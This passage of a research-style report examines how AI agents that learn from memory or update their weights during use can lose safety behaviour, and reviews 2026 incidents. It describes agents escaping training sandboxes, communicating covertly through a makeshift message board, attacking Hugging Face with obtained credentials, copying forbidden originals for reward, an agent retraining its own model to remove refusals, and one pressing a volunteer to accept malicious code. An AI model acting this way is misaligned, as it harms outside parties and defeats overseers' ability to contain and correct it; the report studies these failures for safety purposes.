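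They therefore kept the test questions fixed. They built a memory from the first 200 interactions, asked 40 questions without letting the agent save anything, then repeated the test with 400 interactions, and so on. They attributed an unsafe reply to the memory only if the same model replied safely without memory and they could trace the harmful content to a retrieved record. They tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registry.

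In the invented offices, designs that searched the whole history reached rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent as the memory grew. A design that retrieved only recent interactions mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the questions had already caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen questions produced lower rates but the same upward trend.

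Many of these failures were unrelated to a bias towards acting. An agent might put one patient's details in a reply to another patient, or use an old address after somebody had corrected it. Summaries also caused errors. In one case, a summary merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither original email.

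The researchers also tested OpenClaw, the type of agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and a similar system called SecLaw. Each of 20 tests included the agent's own note of a workflow that would expose passwords or other credentials if run again. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless development work. Exposure became more common in all seven combinations of model and system, and no agent pointed out the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10 per cent on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent on SecLaw, a difference of four tests.

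This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that extra text had little effect. But their extra text consisted of instructions, whereas the text here described routine work with configurations and services, which may have made handling credentials look normal. The text here could also be much longer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that both content and volume contributed, but they didn't test an equal amount of neutral text, so the two effects are hard to separate.

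The studies also differ in how quickly memory caused harm. Harm rose early and then levelled off in most of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, rose suddenly in the refund run, and rose gradually in the office tests. These patterns are compatible, because a single record can suddenly change one kind of behaviour, while an average over many different questions rises slowly as more such records accumulate. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the interactions, most of the upward trend remained, which suggests that the trend depends mainly on what the memory contains.

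### Near-misses that look like successes

As with the notes from users, most of the harm in these experiments came from lessons rather than trials. But the records also affect how an agent judges risky trials, probably making them look safer than they are.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder without checking its contents, and the folder happens to be empty. The task succeeds, so the agent may save a procedure that skips the check. The record of this near-miss looks the same as the record of a deletion that was never risky. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so it could save a warning after a deletion that visibly went wrong, but not after a near-miss, which the agent doesn't recognise as a failure. This is an inference from how the designs work, since none of these studies counted near-misses.

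An accurate store can still mislead an agent. Suppose that deleting without looking destroys 1,000 minutes of work 2 per cent of the time, and that looking first takes one minute and prevents the loss. Skipping the check loses 20 minutes of work on average, so the agent should always look. But after 50 deletions, about 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰) of agents that never look would have only successes on record.

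Even if the store contains failures in their true proportion, the agent may not retrieve them. If 2 per cent of the records are failures and the agent retrieves three at random, all three will be successes 94 per cent of the time (0.98³). Retrieval by similarity could do better by returning a relevant failure, or worse by returning only the most routine cases.

The remedies tested so far reduce an agent's reliance on its records but don't supply the missing information. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as "references" and decide independently, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4, and unsafe choices in the 40 shortcut cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved records before the agent answers. It caught 97 per cent of the harmful cases in the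 medical practice and 98 per cent in the registry, but judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. It also looks for records that don't belong in the current task, so it may miss a record of a lucky deletion, which would seem to belong in the next task.

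## Models that update their own weights while in use

A bad lesson is harder to remove from a model's weights than from a memory file, where a person can find the note and delete it. Training spreads the lesson across a vast number of parameters that nobody can read like a note. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. These agents may change their weights or only the software around them, and the evidence on those that change their own weights still comes mostly from laboratories.

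### Discarding or keeping the change

Test-time training adapts a model to the input it is handling. Suppose the input is a visual puzzle with a few solved grids and one unsolved grid, like those that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The system goes through four steps:

1. It builds a small training set from the input. It can rotate, flip or resize the solved grids, because it knows their answers.
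2. It measures how badly the model predicts those answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It usually does this several times.
3. The adapted model answers the unsolved puzzle.
4. The system restores the original weights or keeps the new ones.

Each adjustment in the second step has the form

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; D(x)).

Here x is the input, D(x) is the training set built from it, and L is the model's error on that set. The system moves the weights θ against the gradient ∇L with step size η.

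If the system restores the original weights θ₀ every time, a bad update can spoil only one answer. If it keeps the changes, the weights after n inputs are

θₙ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ,

where Δ₁ is the change made for the first input, and so on. Every later answer then depends on all the earlier changes. The changes also affect one another, because the system calculates each one from weights that the previous ones have already altered.

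Suppose one request in a thousand produces a bad update. The update spoils the answer to that request and, if the system keeps it, 1 per cent of all later answers. Over 10,000 requests, a system that discards each update after the request gives about 10 bad answers, while one that keeps its updates gives about 510. Over 20,000 requests, the totals are about 20 and 2,020. The benefits of good updates accumulate in the same way, which is why a system might keep them.

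The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November 2026 preprint in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, without any training. In the best of eight reported sessions, the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight, it withdrew its edit. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started with the model reset to its original weights, so neither gains nor damage could build up across sessions. The result has no known independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

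### SEAL and the notes a model writes for itself

Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed SEAL to make lasting changes to a model's weights. The model writes its own training material, which they call a self-edit, and then trains on it. They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten version is easier to learn from.

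SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a text, writes a self-edit and is fine-tuned, or briefly trained further, on it. The outer loop tests the updated model and gives the self-edit a reward of 1 if the model performs better, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then train the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones. They had to score each self-edit on the current version of the model, because a self-edit that helps one version may not help the next. Cursor needs fresh data for Tab for a similar reason.

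In the puzzle experiment, a self-edit specified the training settings and how to vary the solved grids. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, solved none of the eight test puzzles when it only saw the examples in its input. Self-edits from the untrained model succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts, and SEAL succeeded in 72.5 per cent (29 of 40). The researchers had chosen puzzles that this model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings designed by people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to choose good training settings, but it provides little evidence about puzzles in general.

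The other experiment tested whether a model could learn facts. Qwen2.5-7B read passages from SQuAD, a public set of texts with questions, and wrote notes on what followed from them. After being fine-tuned on the notes, it had to answer questions without seeing the passage. The researchers also tried notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI.

| Training material | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages together |
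|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The single-passage test had 974 questions, so the 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much. The 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is better evidence of a real difference. Either way, a small model learned to write notes that helped it about as much as a much larger model's notes did. GPT-4.1 wasn't trained to write such notes, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model understood the passages better.

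Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model one passage after another and kept each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it didn't collapse. Researchers call a substantial loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Nothing in SEAL prevents it, because the reward depends only on questions about the new passage. An edit that taught the model the passage but ruined its arithmetic would still get a reward of 1. The researchers suggest penalising edits that make earlier tasks worse, but this would protect only the tasks that were tested. They didn't test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

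SEAL's exploration is safe in the sense that a failed trial wastes only computing time. For each passage, the researchers tried five self-edits on separate copies of the model and kept the best. Each test took about 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of training took about six hours on two specialised processors. A system that learns from live events lacks this protection because it can't make five attempts at the same event and keep the best.

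In SEAL, people write the template that tells the model what kind of notes to produce, but in a follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model writes its own templates. According to the paper, a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, including code that changes the software around the model, but the study limits self-edits to training data and settings. Without that restriction, a reward that checks one task would leave far more of the model's possible changes unchecked.

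### Learning from one attempt at a time

Fallah and colleagues designed CLaaS for situations where an agent gets only one attempt. The system trains a model in the background while people use it. It learns from stored, scored conversations and changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. CLaaS loads each new adapter into the running model, so users never wait for training. If something goes wrong, the operator can recover the original model by removing the adapter, but this also removes any useful changes learned in training.

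Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B with 100 scenarios. In each, the model had to follow several complex rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the first model improved. The attacks cut the untrained model's compliance from 54.3 to 27.2 per cent. They divided the scenarios into five groups, trained the model on each group in turn, and tested each saved version on all five.

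| Method | Compliance on scenarios not yet seen | Loss on earlier scenarios, in points | Final compliance on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | not applicable | not applicable | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the input text | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The last three rows show different ways of changing the weights. SDPO did best. It uses written feedback as well as a score, so the model learns more from each attempt. The final figures include scenarios the model had trained on, so 61.2 per cent is the better guide to how it would handle new attacks.

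With REINFORCE++, performance improved when the system stored and reused each conversation for up to 25 updates. At 50 updates, training became unstable and performance collapsed because the stored conversations came from a model too different from the current one. In a live service, users would be talking to the degraded model unless someone tested each update before release.

Weight updates clearly improved the model's ability to follow rules under attack here, which is a safety property. But the main experiments don't test whether the model kept its other safety training, and they measure forgetting only on scenarios of the same kind. The feedback was also unusually good, because a reliable checker determined whether the model had obeyed the rules. Fallah and colleagues hope to use signals from the environment and judgements by language models instead. An attacker could then try to fool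 the source of the feedback as well as the model.

### An agent trained by conversation

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes its feedback from whatever follows the agent's action, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judging model reads the reply and scores the action +1, 0 or −1. For example, if the user asks the same question again, the judge should treat that as dissatisfaction.

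Some replies also explain how to improve, as when a user writes that the agent should have checked the file first. The judge turns this into a short hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint in its input, much as Cursor does for Composer. A strange hint can change the model a lot, so the system picks the hint that fits best with what the model was already likely to write and limits the size of each correction.

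In the tests of personal agents, Qwen3-32B simulated a student who wanted help with school mathematics, a teaching assistant who graded the homework, and a teacher who wrote comments on it. The agent ran on a model with 4 billion parameters and updated its weights after every 16 examples. The student wanted to hide the use of AI and asked for a revision whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or a boxed result. The teaching assistant wanted grading responses of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!".

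None of them stated these wishes in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row.

| Simulated user | Weight updates, one model for all three | Weight updates, separate models | Memory software (Mem0), separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
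| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

Weight updates had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, weight updates were no faster on average than memory, and they were slower for the student. This gives developers a reason to pool users, but pooling lets one person's corrections change the model everyone else uses.

The student wanted to mislead a teacher. Avoiding bold text and numbered lists is harmless in itself, but the training rewarded each step towards that goal, and the reward did not account for the teacher's interests.

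The main experiments measured how fast the model learned preferences and how well it did on technical tasks, but not whether it still refused harmful requests. Wang and colleagues name two unsolved problems for real-world use. Malicious or misleading corrections could poison the model, and a model trained on one person's conversations could contain private information that attackers want.

MetaClaw, a framework from four American universities, combines memory with weight updates. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* explains that another model turns each failed task into a written rule, which the agent follows from then on. One common type of rule told the agent to make a backup before a destructive file operation, so experience can also teach an agent to make its trials safer. The system retrains the weights when the user is asleep, away from the keyboard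 or, according to Google Calendar, in a meeting, so a real user would return to a slightly different model. The researchers tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays.

### What has reached products

CLaaS, OpenClaw-RL and MetaClaw learned from simulated users or prepared tasks in their published tests. Cursor's coding assistant learned from live use, but from the pooled feedback of many programmers. As of late 2026, none of these systems is a frontier product confirmed to update its weights from an individual user's conversations.

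This doesn't prove that no such product exists. CLaaS works behind an ordinary chat interface, so a user couldn't easily tell whether the model was learning. OpenClaw-RL is open source, so people can run it on their own agents without waiting for a large company to adopt it. The laboratory results show that the method works on small models, but not how often it goes wrong with real users.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

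The weights that help a model answer a cooking question also affect whether it refuses a request for help with fraud. Training on one kind of request can therefore change the response to another, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

A deliberately simple model shows how. Suppose the chance that a model complies with a request depends on a score

s = a − b·d,

where a is its general readiness to follow instructions, d is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight it gives to danger. The probability of complying is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a = 1 and b = 5, the model complies with 73 per cent of harmless requests and 1.8 per cent of dangerous ones.

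Suppose a developer then trains the model only on helpful answers to harmless requests. This raises a, say to 4, but leaves b unchanged because d is 0 in every example. The model now complies with 98 per cent of harmless requests and 27 per cent of dangerous ones. It still recognises danger as well as before, but its greater readiness to help offsets more of its caution. Real models have billions of weights and no single number for readiness, so the example shows only that training can make a model comply with more dangerous requests without anyone intending harm.

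Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found this effect in two models of the time. They fine-tuned each model on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested it on 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many received the worst rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
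|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images | 0% | 18.8% |

The researchers suggest that the models partly forgot their safety training, or that training for helpfulness worked against it. Adding safety examples helped but didn't restore the original behaviour. Mixing 500 of them into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent. A user with bad intentions could do much more damage, since training on just 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo respond to almost any harmful instruction.

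These models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for 2026 models. Systems such as CLaaS may also do less damage. Qi and colleagues trained their models to imitate fixed answers, whereas CLaaS uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and Fallah and colleagues cite research suggesting that this causes less forgetting. LoRA adapters may help too. But Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches and larger steps generally did more harm, and an agent that learns from one person has to use small batches.

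CLaaS and OpenClaw-RL both limit how much one update can change the model, but many permitted updates can still add up to a large change. Changing only a few weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. In an experiment at MIT described by The Rio Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. A harmful edit could involve equally few weights.

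### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

More recent evidence, about a narrower kind of refusal, comes from the AI testing lab Irregular. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the lab assigned a coding agent to maintain an application built on one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which also powered the agent. Users had supposedly complained about wrong answers, and the agent was to make sure the application handled their questions. Although nobody told it to train anything, the agent retrained the model and deployed the new version, which changed the model it was running on.

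In another test, Irregular had trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors. It then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model again, and the restriction disappeared. Irregular had also planted six invented pieces of private data in the training material. After retraining, the model could reproduce three of them, including a home address, without access to the original data. Wang and colleagues had warned about this privacy problem.

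The tests took place in a secured environment, and removing the refusals was an obvious way for the agent to address the complaint about them. A ban on discussing fictional competitors is also much narrower than a model's general safety training. The results don't show that an agent would remove that training, or how often agents would retrain a model when they could repair the application another way.

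A developer's decision to freeze a model may not keep it frozen. If an agent can access the weights and the tools for training them, whether the model changes depends on the agent's permissions and choices. This matters most for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. An agent that can access its model only through a company's interface can't overwrite the weights, although some companies let customers fine-tune their own version.

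Deploying a retrained model is also a trial in the sense of the 2016 paper, because the agent can't be sure how the new version will behave and users encounter it immediately. The agent can normally inspect the outcome of a risky command and correct its mistake, but a mistake in retraining may have changed the model the agent uses to detect mistakes.

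## Agents in training and testing that reached real systems in 2026

Developers relied on sandboxes to keep models' exploration out of the real world during training. In 2026 OpenAI found that agents in its training runs and tests had reached the internet. Some had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of these agents was serving customers, so the incidents show that sandboxes can fail to contain exploration even before a model is deployed.

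### The training runs of May and June

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to reinforcement learning runs for research models that the company didn't plan to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to contact one another, but they found ways to get both.

According to OpenAI's technical report, this began on 8 May, when an agent was given a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet, and in the process left a file in an internal service that agents used to install software. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the same service asking other agents for a file it was missing. Others soon found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message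 board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.

In the training runs, the results of such actions could change the policy, and sometimes did. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a positive reward, so training made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the runs used to train the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of legitimate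 training in which agents work together through an approved tool.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled later alarms didn't grasp its significance. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that the model made mistakes.

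The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board were among those 198.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.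 Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two events the next day.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the published paper on ExploitGym describes a second check, on how the agent obtained the flag, and the agents assumed that OpenAI used it. Many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. They gained nothing by doing so, because OpenAI's version had no second check and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

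The break-in was harm from the trial, because the agents damaged another company's security by trying things whose outcome they didn't know. An AI classifier listed opportunistic exploration as one motive for 44 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but METR had no time to check the labels carefully. Harm also came from what the agents learned, because they repeated the false belief about scoring on the board and hundreds acted on it.

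### Experiments for the benefit of other agents

Some agents ran what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which could make them fail their own task but would produce information for the other agents. In one kind, an agent left behind a small program that would report on the scoring after the agent submitted its answer. The agent would no longer be running by then, so it couldn't use the report, and a malfunction might make it fail the task. The agent that proposed the idea removed its own program shortly before submitting because it judged the risk too high for the remaining benefit. Other agents went ahead, and one report included part of the command that started the scoring.

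In another experiment, some agents wanted to test whether they could deliberately reset the environment they ran in, and one agreed to try it despite the risk of an unrecoverable crash. Its transcript ends right after the attempt. The others waited, concluded that the agent was permanently lost, and posted a warning against repeating the test. After that, agents were much more careful about forcing resets.

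With a shared store, such a trial can be worthwhile for the group even if the agent that runs it will never use the answer. Suppose an agent gives up a chance q of passing its own task in order to run an experiment. With probability p the experiment works, and it then raises the chance of success of each of N other agents by g. The group gains on average if

pNg > q.

With q = 0.1, p = 0.05 and g = 0.02, the experiment benefits the group on balance once more than 100 other agents can use the result. With 1,200 agents, the group gains 1.2 passes and loses 0.1 on average, but the agent that runs the experiment bears the loss and gets none of the gain.

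These numbers are invented, but the formula helps explain whom the agents recruited. Coordinating agents assigned recruiters to look for agents with little computing budget left. Recruiters also pressed agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. For both groups q is close to zero, so almost any useful result justifies the risk. The formula omits damage to outsiders. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

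### What the agents learned from one another

The message board served as persistent memory for the whole group, because an agent's messages remained even if a reset returned it to an earlier state. When one agent's budget was running low, it gave a file of findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then skipped an inspection that the first agent had already made. The board also helped agents correct some mistakes. The theory that a shortage of computer memory caused the unexplained resets lost support when other agents reported resets without a shortage. Other mistakes spread through the group. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded several others to hurry their experiments. METR believes that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

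Neither METR nor OpenAI says explicitly whether any weights changed during the July runs. OpenAI consistently calls the runs evaluations, which normally measure a model without training it. The weights were therefore probably fixed during the attack, and the agents learned from one another through text. This worked in the same way as an agent's persistent memory, except that many more agents read the text. It wasn't continual learning after deployment, because the main model had never been released.

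The training runs of May and June had already changed the agents' weights, which may be why erasing the board achieved so little. Agents built a new board about a day after testing resumed. OpenAI points out that these agents had been trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed, so the habit may already have been in their weights. This evidence is only suggestive, because a capable model might have had the idea without that training. METR found that the agent behind the main July board came up with the idea while looking for other ways to get around its task.

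Agents can also leave behind material that helps a different model. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model, with different post-training, found secret keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. They didn't have to repeat the trials that had produced the keys.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge and identified 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Some agents left accounts and materials on the internet that later agents could reuse, though the article doesn't report that any did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer who maintains a real software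 project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access in these tests, so no sandbox failed. Cleaning up after such a test requires finding everything the agents created on other people's services, which is harder than deleting a memory file.

### The training run of 20 September

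Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the next incident, which took place during training. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned unrelated results. The agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and searched the benchmark's data for the answer, but did not find it. It then tested whether it could reach the internet, and eventually received an answer from an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and 4 asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

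The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training this model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

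That last detail makes this a clear case of exploration risk as the 2016 paper described it, although the harm was trivial. The reward was correct, but the agent still reached a real system because a penalty can teach a policy only after the policy has tried the action. If a policy tries a forbidden route once in 100,000 attempts and training hasn't yet reduced that rate, a million attempts will include about ten such trials, which wouldn't matter in a working sandbox.

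OpenAI announced the pause hours after saying that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one, agents collecting information from the Department of Education's website found and used developer keys. In another, agents reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents don't appear to have disclosed any non-public information. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, after one in reinforcement learning that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

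### Leaking exploration or poor containment

One explanation of these incidents is that exploration risk never went away, because language models had been exploring all along in sandboxes that did not fully contain them. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, suspected this before OpenAI published its report. He thought it was key to what went wrong that the behaviour arose while a model was in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, says the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

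The other explanation is that the agents were pursuing goals with too much access and too little supervision, and would have done the same without learning anything. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. The July data gives this view some support, because it points to two factors that don't require a change in weights. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and they concentrated on tasks that may have had no solution.

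The two explanations lead to different expectations about agents that learn in deployment.

| Question | If exploration leaked | If containment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Would a frozen agent with no lasting memory be safer? | Yes, because it can't build on forbidden actions that worked | Not much, given the same task and access |
| How would forbidden actions change over months of use? | They would become more common wherever they succeed and go unpunished | They would stay about as common unless the tasks or access changed |
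| What would help most? | Controlling what agents keep and what earns reward | Restricting access, monitoring, and letting agents give up on impossible tasks |

Neither explanation covers every incident. The first fits the training runs of May and June, when forbidden actions earned reward and became more common. It also fits the 20 September incident in part, since the agent was trying out an action during training, but there is no evidence that it had learned to do so from earlier successes. The second fits the British tests, where agents with no reported learning between runs still went out of bounds. Explaining the July attack requires both. The agents probably didn't learn through their weights during the attack, but earlier training seems to have made them more likely to attempt it, and the message board let hundreds of them build on one another's results. Nobody has published a comparison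 of the same model on the same tasks with and without a shared store, which would settle how much the learning mattered.

Such a comparison would matter for deployed agents because they have different safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An agent that learns on the job should keep most of that protection if the problem was containment, but if the problem was learning, it could gradually lose the protection as it collects successes from outside its limits. In the Princeton experiments, a saved note often outweighed a standing instruction to be careful, which gives some reason to worry about such a loss.

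## Safety tests and laws written for models that do not change

Most safety testing happens before release, and regulators rely heavily on the results. This works as long as people use the same model that the developer tested, but tests done before release can't detect whether an agent's safeguards weaken afterwards.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in any of 3,000 independent test tasks. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. An evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

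If the agent takes a million actions a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, an evaluator would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Pre-release evaluation can find common faults but is poor at ruling out rare ones, even when the model never changes.

The bound also holds only if the test tasks resemble the agent's real work and the agent stays the same. Memory alone can change how an agent behaves. In the Princeton experiments, saved notes made agents careless, and tests with an empty memory would not have detected this.

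The evaluator could repeat the tests after every change. Cursor has produced a new checkpoint of its coding assistant about every five hours, or about 4.8 a day, and evaluates each one before release. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute. The table shows how many tests each case would need at 3,000 per version.

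| Case | New versions a day | Tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 4.8 | 14,400 |
| A million personal assistants, each updated once a day | 1 million | 3 billion |
| 500 company models, each updated every minute | 720,000 | 2.16 billion |

Software could run 14,400 short tests a day, but that many tests would be expensive if each took an agent several hours. Running billions of tests is not feasible. Chan concludes that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually.

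Small changes are also hard to detect. Suppose a model starts with a failure rate of zero and every update adds 0.001 percentage points. Each update adds an average of 0.03 failures per 3,000 tests, so comparing each checkpoint with the previous one will almost never reveal a difference. After 100 updates, or about three weeks on the five-hour cycle, a model that takes a million actions a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. An evaluator is much more likely to notice the decline by comparing the latest checkpoint with the original release, because the latest one would fail about three of the 3,000 tests.

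### A hypothetical coding assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over the next six months, the test results could become outdated in several ways.

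CodeBot might learn more about attacks from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. The evaluators' finding that its ability was limited would then be out of date, even though nobody intended to make it more dangerous.

CodeBot's refusals might also weaken. Some users object when it refuses, often because they really are security professionals or are just trying to finish their work. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in usually pleases people. A criminal who gets malware from it is satisfied too, so CodeBot can't learn from this signal to tell criminals from legitimate users.

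The last possibility is that CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and becomes more cautious when it sees them. The tests would then measure only how it behaves during tests. Repeating them could make this worse if the results feed back into training, as Chan also describes. An evaluator can reduce this danger by switching off learning during the test, but that doesn't help if the model has already learned to recognise tests from other experience.

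Weaker refusals are the most plausible of these changes because laboratory results support them. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning two older models on harmless instructions made them answer harmful requests more often. The idea that a model will learn to recognise tests from ordinary use is more speculative, and the CodeBot example is not evidence for it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits its argument to changes in weights, because these are harder to reverse than changes to memory. But a note saved to memory can also make a test result obsolete, and the developer has to know about the note before anyone can delete it.

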